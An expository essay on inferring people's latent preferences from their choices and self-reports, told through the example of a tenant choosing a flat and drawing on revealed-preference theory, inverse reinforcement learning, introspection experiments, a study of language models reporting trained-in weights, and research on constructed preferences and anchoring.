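# Learning latent preferences from choices when people cannot reliably introspect their values

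## Choices, statements and hidden preferences

Preference inference means working out what people want from evidence such as their choices. Economists, market researchers and developers of AI systems all do it. Most of their methods assume that people already know what they want, which is false in some ordinary situations.

Suppose Anna has to choose between two flats at the same rent. One is bright but faces a busy road, and the other is quiet but rather dark. She has seen both twice and leans towards the bright one, but when a friend asks what matters most to her in a home, she cannot give an answer she is confident in. She then rents the bright flat.

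A letting agent who hopes to find Anna a better flat next year wants to know how much she cares about light and how much about quiet. Her preference is *latent*, meaning nobody observes it directly, so the agent has to infer it from what she did or what she says.

### Revealed preference

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. Under the basic rule in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019), a consumer who picks bundle x when she could have had bundle y reveals a preference for x over y. Anna chose the bright flat when she could have had the quiet one for the same money, so by this rule she prefers the bright one.

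The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea of revealed preference in 1938, in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, though the name came ten years later. His test, the weak axiom, is that someone who has revealed a preference for x over y must not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. If the same two flats come up next spring at the same rent and Anna takes the quiet one this time, she fails the test. In 1967 Sydney Afriat extended this kind of test to any finite record of purchases. He proved that a record passes exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits it. Such a function gives each option a number, and it fits if the buyer always took the affordable option with the highest number. The buyer need not know the function or be able to say anything sensible about it.

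Nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as pleasure or satisfaction and considered introspection sufficient proof that it existed. McFadden (2013) remarks in *The New Science of Pleasure* that on this view the pursuit of happiness "explained everything, and predicted nothing". Hands (2007) writes in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* that by the early twentieth century scientists no longer accepted introspection as a form of observation, and economic theory based on it looked vulnerable. Economists turned instead to rankings, which require only that a consumer prefers tea to coffee, not a measure of how much.

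Samuelson thought the ranking theory of utility still relied too much on introspection. If introspection cannot show an economist how utility behaves, he argued, many people will doubt that it can show how a consumer trades one good off against another, and the theory still needed assumptions about those trade-offs. He hoped to free the theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes). By 1947, however, he allowed that a theory about choices and a theory about preferences could complement each other.

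These economists were concerned with what they could know about a consumer, and hardly considered whether she might be wrong about herself. McFadden notes that the theory that grew out of their work didn't allow for uncertainty about tastes. He also quotes Frank Taussig, who conceded in 1912 that people sometimes buy foolishly but insisted that a purchase proves conclusively that the thing has utility for the buyer. On the strictest version of this view, a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, so there is no latent preference to find. Anna cannot choose against her preferences, even if she comes to bitterly regret the lease.

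The philosopher Daniel Hausman has long criticized this position. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) called revealed preference an unclear concept and said that economists should abandon it. A central difficulty is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Anna, for example, may have taken the bright flat because the agent told her that the traffic stops at ten. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) defends the alternative view, that a preference is a person's own overall comparison of the options, against challenges from Erik Angner, Francesco Guala and Johanna Thoma. The dispute continues, but anyone who asks whether Anna made a mistake must at least agree with Hausman that her choice is evidence of what she prefers, rather than the preference itself.

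A large strength of Anna's signed lease as evidence of her preferences is that she will have to pay rent on it every month. Its weakness is that it reflects both what she wants and what she thinks she is getting, and the agent can't observe the two separately.

### Stated preference

A stated preference is one a person reports in words, ratings or answers to hypothetical questions. The agent might ask Anna how much more rent she would pay for a quiet bedroom. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) describes two common formats. In contingent valuation, the researcher asks people whether they would vote for some change at a given cost. In a choice experiment, people pick between alternatives that differ in several attributes, such as rent, light, noise and distance from work.

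Studying preferences through hypothetical choices is older than Samuelson's proposal. McFadden recounts how the psychologist Leon Thurstone presented a study of hypothetical consumer choices to economists in 1932, and how the economists who noticed it dismissed it, partly because the choices were hypothetical. The method came back because it can measure preferences for things that have no purchase records, such as a bright, quiet flat that hasn't been built yet, or the continued existence of a wetland that people will never visit. Johnston and colleagues say that surveys are the only available way to value things like the wetland's existence.

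Thurstone's critics had a point, because people say they would pay more than they actually do. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias. *Guidelines for the application of Stated Preference methods* (2026), from the European marine biodiversity project MARBEFES, still lists it as the main disadvantage of the approach. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21%, while *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 87 contingent-valuation studies, puts it at a factor of two. Part of the difference is presumably due to the goods, since shoppers have bought shampoo before and have some idea what they would pay for it, whereas few people have ever paid for cleaner water in a distant bay.

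How well stated choices predict behaviour also depends on the task. McFadden reads the record as showing that they predict it best when people pick among a few realistic, familiar and fully described products and have some chance of actually getting what they pick. He considers rating scales less reliable. Yet Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer a price from responses such as choices, overstated real willingness to pay by more than direct questions about price did. Both findings can be right, because a survey may forecast well which car people will buy and still exaggerate what they would pay for it.

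All these studies use real behaviour as the standard. The definition of hypothetical bias that Xhakollari and Asioli (2025) adopt includes this assumption, since it describes the bias as the deviation that arises because researchers collected choices in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. This seems reasonable for shampoo but less obviously so for Anna, because her signature on the lease and her answer on the form may both come from the same shaky idea of what she wants.

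### How likely is the better option?

People do not choose the same way every time, so anyone who infers values from choices needs a *choice model*, an assumed rule that turns values into probabilities of choosing. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, which economists know as the logit. Write b for the value Anna places on the bright flat and q for the value she places on the quiet one. The rule gives

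P(bright) = exp(beta × b) / (exp(beta × b) + exp(beta × q)),

and dividing top and bottom by exp(beta × b) turns this into

P(bright) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (b − q))).

The probability that she chooses a flat depends only on the difference in value between the two flats and on beta, which measures how closely her choices follow her values. If the bright flat is worth 1 more to her than the quiet one, she takes it with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, at beta = 1. At beta = 3 the probability rises to 95%, and at beta = 0 she is equally likely to choose either flat. The rule also makes mistakes rarer when the difference in value is larger. At beta = 1, she has a 52% chance of picking the better flat when the difference is only 0.1, and a 95% chance when it is 3.

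Researchers call someone who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational, but they differ on what its randomness represents. Economists have often attributed it to features of the flat or of Anna that the analyst cannot see, in which case she may be making no mistakes. AI researchers more commonly treat it as the result of her mistakes.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry model in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each item's strength is exp(beta × value), the formula is the Boltzmann rule for two options. AI developers commonly use this model when they train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

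### From single choices to whole courses of behaviour

Reinforcement learning methods start from a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome or action a number representing how much someone values it, and then search for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. For Anna, the behaviour would include the listings she opened and then closed, and the hour she spent on a bus to see a place near the park.

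Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, state the problem in a way that shows its similarity to economics. An agent acts nearly optimally with respect to its own preferences, in an environment whose workings the observer knows. The observer cannot see the agent's rewards and estimates them from the situations the agent was in and what it did. Because an action now affects what is possible later, the value in the choice rule becomes the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. An hour on a bus, which has little value in itself, may have a high value in this sense because of what it makes possible later.

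They report that the method can recover preferences accurately even when the agent acts suboptimally, and can then find behaviour that serves those preferences better than the agent's own did. In their model, however, the agent knows its rewards and sometimes fails to act on them, because its choices vary around the best one, as under the Boltzmann rule. The choice rule has no term for an agent that is wrong about its own rewards, so the method may not help Anna as much as this result suggests.

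Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, took up IRL because they lack the predefined objective that reinforcement learning usually starts with. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an inference culture in economics, which focuses on recovering people's objectives from data, with a control culture in engineering, which typically takes the objective as given and works out how to act. The rules of chess supply an objective, but someone has to write one for a flat-hunting assistant, and people are bad at this. For example, an assistant told to minimise only rent and travel time could choose a damp basement next to the station. Learning the reward function from behaviour looked like a way to avoid writing it by hand. But engineers then took on the economists' problem of inferring objectives and the economists' habit of assuming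 that the person being observed knows what she wants.

### Three meanings of "latent"

In the models above, a latent preference is hidden only from the observer. Anna knows that she puts light before quiet, but the agent does not. Inferring her values is therefore an ordinary estimation problem. Each choice is a noisy reading of her values, and Bayes' rule determines how far each one should shift the agent's opinion. More choices give a better estimate. Because Anna knows her values, he could also just ask her.

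A preference can also be hidden from the chooser. Suppose that traffic noise would wear Anna down over a winter, and that after a year in each flat she would be sure the quiet one suited her better. She has never lived on a main road, and she believes that light is what she needs. Her *self-estimate*, which is what she currently believes about her own values, therefore differs from those values. She can only choose by her self-estimate, and she reports it if the agent asks what she values. (Psychologists have a good deal of evidence that people misjudge the reasons for their own choices.) The agent now has two unknowns, her values and her beliefs about them, and he needs an account of how the beliefs depend on the values and on her experience. He would learn mainly about her beliefs from further choices between listings. He would learn more about her values if she moved to the main road and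 told him in March that she was sleeping badly.

Anna may also have no preference yet. She might never have weighed light against quiet until she saw the question on the agent's form, and then have based her answer on whatever was on her mind, perhaps a bad night at a friend's place the week before. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. If the agent treats her answer as a measurement of some fixed quantity, the number he gets will partly reflect his form. He can sensibly estimate how her answers vary with the wording and the occasion. To get a single preference out of that, he has to decide which conditions count, such as a week's thought and a night in each flat, and he cannot infer those conditions from her choices.

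The signed lease is compatible with any of these explanations, and they call for different advice. If Anna knows what she prefers, the agent should show her more bright flats on main roads. If she is wrong about her preferences, showing her more of them would help her repeat a mistake. If she had no preference before he asked, he should probably be slow to base next year's search on the one lease she signed that Friday.

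### Persistent error and momentary noise

Anna's choices can fail to reflect her values because of momentary noise or a persistent error. *Momentary noise* varies randomly from one choice to the next, such as when she is tired or the sun comes out during a viewing, so observing repeated choices helps with it. A *persistent error* is a mistake in her self-estimate that is the same at every choice, so repetition doesn't help.

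Suppose a letting site shows Anna a hundred pairs of flats, each with the same contrast between light and quiet, and asks her to pick one from each pair. Suppose also that the bright flat is worth 1 more to her, that she knows this, and that beta is 1. She picks the bright flat about 73 times, give or take 4 or 5. An analyst who knows beta can recover the difference in value from these picks, since the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. With more pairs, the noise averages out and the estimate approaches the true difference. With ten thousand pairs, the typical sampling error in the share of bright picks is below half a percentage point.

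If the values are reversed, the quiet flat is worth 1 more to her, but she believes on every viewing that the bright one is worth 1 more. With beta still at 1, she again picks the bright flat about 73 times in a hundred, because the choice rule operates on what she believes. The analyst runs the same calculation and again concludes that the bright flat is worth 1 more. He has measured her self-estimate correctly but has the sign of her preference wrong, and ten thousand more pairs would make him more confident in the wrong answer.

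Testing Anna's choices against the weak axiom would not reveal the problem either. The test detects reversals, which come from noise. If Anna were mistaken about herself but perfectly consistent, she would choose the bright flat every time and pass.

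## What people can report about their own choices

If Anna is consistently wrong about herself, her choices will not reveal the error, so the letting agent might instead ask her which flat she picked, how much light and quiet counted in her choice, or how she expects to feel there in February. Psychologists' experiments suggest that how well introspection, a person's direct awareness of her own mind, works depends a great deal on the question, although psychologists have often discussed it as if people either had it or lacked it.

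### The stockings

Much of the modern distrust of people's explanations for their choices goes back to a small shop study described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look at the interviewer.

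People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. In another of their studies, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moved readers were, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the passage's effect. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

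This match between readers and non-readers suggested to Nisbett and Wilson that people explain their own reactions as an outsider would, by consulting a common-sense theory about what affects people. On this account, their explanations are right whenever the theory happens to be right. Anna's explanation that light mattered to her would come from her belief that light generally matters in a flat.

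Nisbett and Wilson were more careful than many who later cited them. They admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also said that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. Testing that would take different experiments, such as ones in which researchers alert people to attend to their own thinking while they choose.

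The most damaging criticism concerns the question the interviewer asked. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that a fair test of awareness has to ask about whatever actually drove the choice, and that the stockings study may not have done so. Shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right, switching to each new pair if it was at least as good as the last. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would lead to the right-most pair even if shoppers cared only about quality and order, so they could honestly deny that position swayed them. The rule does not explain why shoppers thought their pair was better than the others. But an interviewer who asks which pair is best is practically asking for an answer about quality, and any answer that ranks one identical pair above another is false.

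Newell and Shanks also drew the wider conclusion that psychologists have exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions, but not everyone accepted it. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that the quality of the evidence depends on how well awareness is measured, but thought the review understated the amount of evidence for these influences. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. For example, a shopper might know that she compared one item with the next without knowing why she started on the left.

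The shoppers' denials that position influenced them may be rather good evidence about what they valued, even if they are poor evidence about what caused their choices. Presumably none of them wanted stockings *because* they were on the right. If the agent fitted values to their choices alone and included position as a feature, he would conclude that they did.

### Which option did I choose?

The stockings result shows a pattern across a group, but it can't show which people were wrong about their own choices, because some of those who took the right-hand pair would have taken it anyway. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals who are wrong.

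In one experiment, 120 people each saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of those trials, he used a card trick, with a second card hidden behind each photograph, to hand them the face they had just rejected. The switch took about two seconds.

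People noticed 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. Johansson and colleagues then interviewed them, explained the trick, and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspect photographs. Counting all these claims raised the total to no more than 26%. People were no better at spotting a switch when the faces looked less alike. Those who could take as long as they liked did somewhat better, but with dissimilar faces they still noticed at most 27% of the switches at the time. In an earlier computer version, eye tracking confirmed that people had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

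Raters judged that people explained their supposed choice of a face they had rejected with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their choice of a face they had picked. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, which can't have been why they chose the original face a few seconds earlier. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising a smile when the woman in the substituted photo looked solemn. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said that they would have noticed if someone had switched the faces.

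The experiment shows that people may keep very little of a casual choice in mind. The faces belonged to strangers and nothing depended on the choice, so Anna might still notice if the agent gave her the keys to the other flat. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches if their task had been to look for them.

An observer can deal with that easily by writing down what people choose. He has more trouble with their reasons, since a fluent and confident reason may belong to a choice that the person never made. (Researchers have since tried similar switches on people who judge the outputs of language models, and giving a reason can itself alter what someone likes. Later sections take up both.)

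### How much did each feature count?

Anna's agent would learn more from hearing how much weight she gave each feature of a flat. If she says that light counted twice as much as quiet, he can use that to rank flats she has never seen. But he needs to know whether the weights she reports are the ones she used.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test so far in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices, each between two options described in a table of nine attributes. In two studies, the options were imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one film they had picked. Each study began with 300 Americans, in a sample that matched the country for age, race and gender.

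After the last choice, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also said how they had combined the attributes, which matters because not everyone weighs everything. The textbook method is to give each option the value

V = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + … + w9 × a9,

where each a is the option's score on an attribute and each w is the weight on it, and then to take the option with the higher V. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. A person can choose on one attribute alone, give equal weight to every attribute she considers, or ignore the size of the differences and just register which option is better on each attribute. They searched for the weights and the method that best explained each person's 100 choices, and compared these with what the person reported. Only 40% of people used the textbook method. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone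 did, so they probably underestimated what people knew.

For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets have the same pattern, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study, which is high for an ability that psychologists have doubted for decades. When Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 decision scientists, their predictions averaged 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32.

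People knew less about the method they used to choose. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The experts had predicted 36% on average, which was almost exactly right for the home studies.

The stocking study suggests that people may have inferred their weights as an outside observer would, by noticing a pattern in the choices they remembered or by relying on a common-sense theory of what matters in a home. To test this, the researchers showed each new participant all the choices that one of the original participants had made, and asked these observers to report that person's weights and method. The observers did worse, even though they earned a bonus for accuracy and the original participants had not. Their average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, or roughly 0.63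 and 0.32. They were also less likely to name the right method.

So people knew something about their choices that an attentive stranger who saw the same record did not. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably came from introspection, but they can't rule out other private knowledge, such as Anna's memory of having hated a small flat. They found that observers who resembled the participant in age, background and so on did no better than other observers, and that people with more experience choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Both results count somewhat against the idea that participants were applying theories about people like themselves.

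### How favourable were the conditions?

Several features of the experiment made accurate reports easier. At the start, Morris and colleagues told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. Nisbett and Wilson said this was one of the conditions their own studies had lacked. People also had to wait seven seconds before each choice, with every attribute labelled in front of them. Someone viewing a real home may be rushed or distracted, and may not have its attributes listed for them.

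About half the people in the home studies seem to have chosen on a single attribute, so naming that attribute was enough to give them a correlation close to 1. This explains the cluster of near-perfect scores but not the whole result, since the averages without these people were still 0.75 and 0.82. In the film study, only 15% of people did this, and leaving them out lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.52. Using only the three attributes that mattered most to each person gave averages of 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films, though a correlation calculated from three points is very noisy for any one person.

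My reading would be too generous if it ignored the spread.

 

Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including people's ratings of their own self-insight, reliably predicted accuracy. The agent therefore can't identify accurate reporters by asking clients whether they are self-aware.

The researchers' caveat about tables seems the most important one for Anna. They think people are plausibly less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has listed the attribute for them. Someone who reads "traffic: heavy" a hundred times can decide to ignore it and remember doing so. If the morning sun in the kitchen puts Anna in a good mood, and she then thinks better of the whole flat, she may have no such decision to remember.

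### Accurate about the wrong weights

Morris and colleagues compared the weights people reported with the weights behind their choices. Their design could not test whether those weights served people well, which is the problem in Anna's case.

Suppose her choices fit weights of 3 for light, 2 for size and 1 for quiet, and she reports exactly these numbers. The correlation between her report and her choices is 1, a perfect score. Now suppose a winter in each flat would convince her that the right weights were 1 for light, 2 for size and 3 for quiet. Her report has a correlation of −1 with those weights, so it ranks her values in reverse order even though it accurately describes the self-estimate behind her choices.

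Her report and her choices both come from that self-estimate, so their agreement does not confirm either one. If they had disagreed, the agent would at least have known that something needed explaining. The report is still useful to him because people sign few leases, and a few questions can make up for many missing choices. A later section covers how much weight to put on each source.

### Weights that researchers planted

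In human studies of this kind, researchers don't know the true weights. Morris and colleagues had to estimate them from choices, assuming that people kept the same weights throughout. They tested their procedure on simulated choosers, but could not directly check its estimates for real people.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training known weights into two OpenAI language models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters who each faced one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, was always shopping for a condo. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, and worked out which option those weights favoured in each of 50 pairs. They then trained the models on these 5,000 choices, without including the weights in the training data.

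The researchers next gave the models new pairs and estimated the attribute weights from the models' choices. These estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

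Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. These figures are not directly comparable with the human ones, because Plunkett and colleagues pooled hundreds of weights from different decisions, whereas the human figures are averages of one correlation per person.

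The planted weights can be used to check the estimates, which have to serve as the truth in a human study. They also rule out common sense as an explanation, because a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Reports from the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, correlated with the new weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. In the human study, the paid observers could only make a common-sense explanation less likely.

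Even so, Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose by certain weights might also have made it likely to state those weights, even if it never inspected how it was choosing. The planted weights also describe only how the models choose. Macbeth never lives in the condo, so there is no fact about whether he would have been happier with lower ceilings.

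### How will I feel?

Anna has to live in her flat, so her prediction about February is closer to what the agent wants to know than any report of her weights. Psychologists call predictions of future feelings affective forecasts. Many studies have found that people often overestimate how strongly future events will affect their feelings, a tendency called the impact bias. One explanation is that people focus on the event and forget what else will be going on. Another is that they underestimate how quickly they will get used to it.

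Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and artifact* (2012) that part of this bias comes from how researchers ask the question. Someone asked to predict how unhappy she will feel in general after her candidate loses an election may think the question is about the loss. When the researchers ask her after the election how she feels in general, she may be thinking about something else. Her two answers then differ even if she correctly predicted her feelings about the loss. In their meta-analysis and experiments, people predicted how strongly they would feel about an event more accurately than how they would feel in general.

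Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out many studies that contradicted it, misclassified or miscoded others, and combined conditions that were meant to produce opposite effects. The two sides disagreed mainly about the initial intensity of feelings. According to Wilson and Gilbert, even their critics accepted that people may overestimate how long feelings last.

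The critics' point only partly reassures a tenant. Anna may accurately predict how annoyed she will be when a lorry wakes her at three in the morning. But before signing a year's lease, she needs to know how much the road will affect her life as a whole, including the hours when she isn't thinking about it. If she judges that by imagining the lorry or the sunlit kitchen, she may give too much weight to whichever one she imagines.

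### What the agent can ask Anna

The agent has the lease, so he doesn't need to ask Anna which flat she took. If he had to rely on her memory, he could trust it for her choice of flat, but he should be wary of it for her choice of a photograph she glanced at on a listing site. He should be even more wary of her reasons for choosing the photograph, because she could probably give equally good reasons for choosing the one she rejected.

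Her account of how much each feature counted deserves much more trust, at least if she compared the flats feature by feature and thought about how she was doing it. He should rely on it less if she decided on the flat as soon as she arrived. Her answer is weak evidence of whether she was swayed by things few people would think of as reasons, such as which flat she viewed last.

He needs her forecast for February more than her other reports, but he should trust it least, especially if he asks about her happiness in general. The question would be easier if he asked about particular things, such as being woken at three, and how often she expects them to happen. He could also arrange for her to spend a night there before she signs anything.

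## Preferences worked out at the moment of choice

When the agent asks Anna how much weight she gives to light, he assumes that she has a weight to report. But she may only work one out when he asks, and then a different question could lead her to a different weight. Many psychologists think such constructed preferences are common. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments in which people answer what looks like the same question in two ways.

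### A table or a calculation

Suppose Anna has something like a table in her head, with a value for every flat, and chooses between two flats by looking up their values and comparing them. The look-up is noisy, so she does not always choose the same way. Alternatively, suppose she has no table and works out a value for each flat only when she has to choose. She then draws on memories of places she has lived in, what she imagines a morning in each new flat would be like, and whatever the listing mentions first.

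These two accounts differ about what happens when she faces the same choice twice. If the table is fixed and the noise is fresh each time, the time between the two choices should not matter. Someone who takes the bright flat 73% of the time will choose the same way twice with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%, whether the choices are a minute or a month apart. If she calculates her values from what is on her mind, she should repeat her choice more often after a minute than after a month, because she is still using much of the same material.

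With a table, the wording of the question shouldn't matter either. If the bright flat has the higher entry, Anna should both choose it and name a higher rent for it. She will make some errors, but they should go in both directions.

Adding an option gives another test. Suppose the agent adds a third flat that is worth as much to her as the quiet one. At beta = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives the bright flat 58% and the other two 21% each, so the odds of bright against quiet stay at 2.7 to 1. Economists also use random utility models, in which the table varies from one occasion to the next, and some of these allow the odds to change. But none of them allows the third flat to make people *more* likely to choose one of the original two.

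The calculation account is harder to refute. A calculation can use almost any input, so the claim that people construct their preferences is, by itself, compatible with nearly any result. The account also doesn't imply that people's answers vary. Someone who works out 7 × 8 from scratch gets 56 every time, and Anna's values will be just as steady if she always starts from the same considerations. When people do give different answers, a theory of construction has to explain which considerations changed and why.

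### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets that were worth nearly the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94. People chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

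Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless answers or poor incentives explained this, so in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) they ran the experiment with real payments. When people in the paid group chose the safer bet, they still priced the long shot higher 70% of the time, compared with 56% in a group who played without real payments. When people in the paid group chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 13% of the time.

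Simple noise would have produced both kinds of reversal at more similar rates. It might still explain some of the gap, because a careless price for the long shot can go as high as $16, while nobody would sensibly price the safer bet above $4. But *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, 1990) traced roughly two-thirds of the reversals to people overpricing the long shot. The usual explanation is that a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts, so people start from $16 and don't adjust down enough.

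Anna could do the same with flats. She might choose the quiet one but name a higher rent for the bright one, because a question about rent makes her think of floor area and the bright flat is larger. The agent can't resolve this conflict by asking both questions again, since she may well give the same two answers.

### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether an irrelevant number could change how much people would pay for goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two bottles of wine. Students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random procedure could turn these answers into real purchases.

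Students with above-median numbers stated prices 57% to 107% higher, depending on the product, than those with below-median numbers. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students would pay more for the keyboard than the trackball, and more for the better wine than the ordinary one.

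Another experiment used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. People heard a sample through headphones and then said how much they would want to be paid to listen to more. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more money when the noise was longer. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the prices was arbitrary but the differences between them made sense.

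If they are right, the consistency tests that economists use are weaker evidence than they seem. A student who always pays more for the better wine can pass those tests even though her social security number partly determines how much she pays.

Other researchers have found smaller anchoring effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found weak effects or none for ordinary goods and for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A later meta-analysis, *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021), found a moderate average effect, with large differences between studies. Preference reversals have held up considerably better than the finding that a random number can double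 what someone will pay.

### The same snacks again

Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people first said how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks. They then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks, and picked the one they had priced higher only 64% of the time. Most people have eaten plenty of crisps and chocolate, so snacks should be a case where they can rely on stored values.

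The researchers tried to predict each choice in two ways, from the person's stated prices and from values inferred from that person's other choices. The inferred values predicted better for 26 of the 30 people. The researchers also simulated people who chose by their stated prices with random noise added, and the stated prices predicted better for these simulated people. So the real participants do not seem to have chosen by their stated prices with random errors.

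Sixty of the pairs came up twice, and people were more likely to pick the same snack both times when the repeat came sooner. A fixed table of values with fresh noise on each choice does not predict this. Zylberberg and colleagues think that a state of mind, such as being hungry or wanting something salty, lasted longer than a single choice and affected what people cared about.

They also fitted a rule under which a snack gains value when someone picks it and loses value when someone rejects it. If the values had never changed, the rule should have worked equally well with the choices in reverse order, but it worked better in the true order. This result reappeared in data from one other experiment but not in data from a second, where people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. (Choosing may itself cause some of the change, since Lee and Holyoak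 (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, found that people's ratings shift towards the snack they choose. A later section deals with this.)

A mood that lasts for an afternoon is neither momentary noise nor a persistent error. It averages out over weeks but hardly at all within one sitting, so it matters when the agent asks his questions. Suppose each of Anna's choices gives him a reading of how much more she values light than quiet. Each reading is her long-run average plus her mood that day, with variance M, plus fresh noise, with variance N. If she makes n choices on each of d days, the average of all the readings has an error variance of

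M/d + N/(d × n).

If M and N are both 1, a hundred choices made in one afternoon leave an error variance of 1.01. Spreading a hundred choices evenly over ten days reduces it to 0.11.

### Rating one, choosing between two

Value tables usually assume fixed weights. If Anna gives light a weight of 3 and quiet a weight of 1, she should use those weights both when she rates a single flat and when she chooses between two. Lee and Hare (2021), in *Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions*, tested this assumption on six data sets in which people had evaluated snacks and also chosen between them. They found that the relative importance of a snack's attributes reliably differed between the two tasks. Models with the same weights for both tasks could not reproduce basic patterns in the choices and fitted them less well than models that let the weights differ. The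 failure to reproduce those patterns is stronger evidence than the worse fit, because the extra flexibility of separate weights would probably improve the fit somewhat anyway.

*Evaluation mode affects choice of healthy and unhealthy Food*, which covers eight studies with 2,024 participants, found that people chose healthy food more often when they judged the options side by side than when they judged them separately. One reason may be that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Someone can easily imagine how a yoghurt tastes, but its fat content may mean little to her until she sees another yoghurt with half as much.

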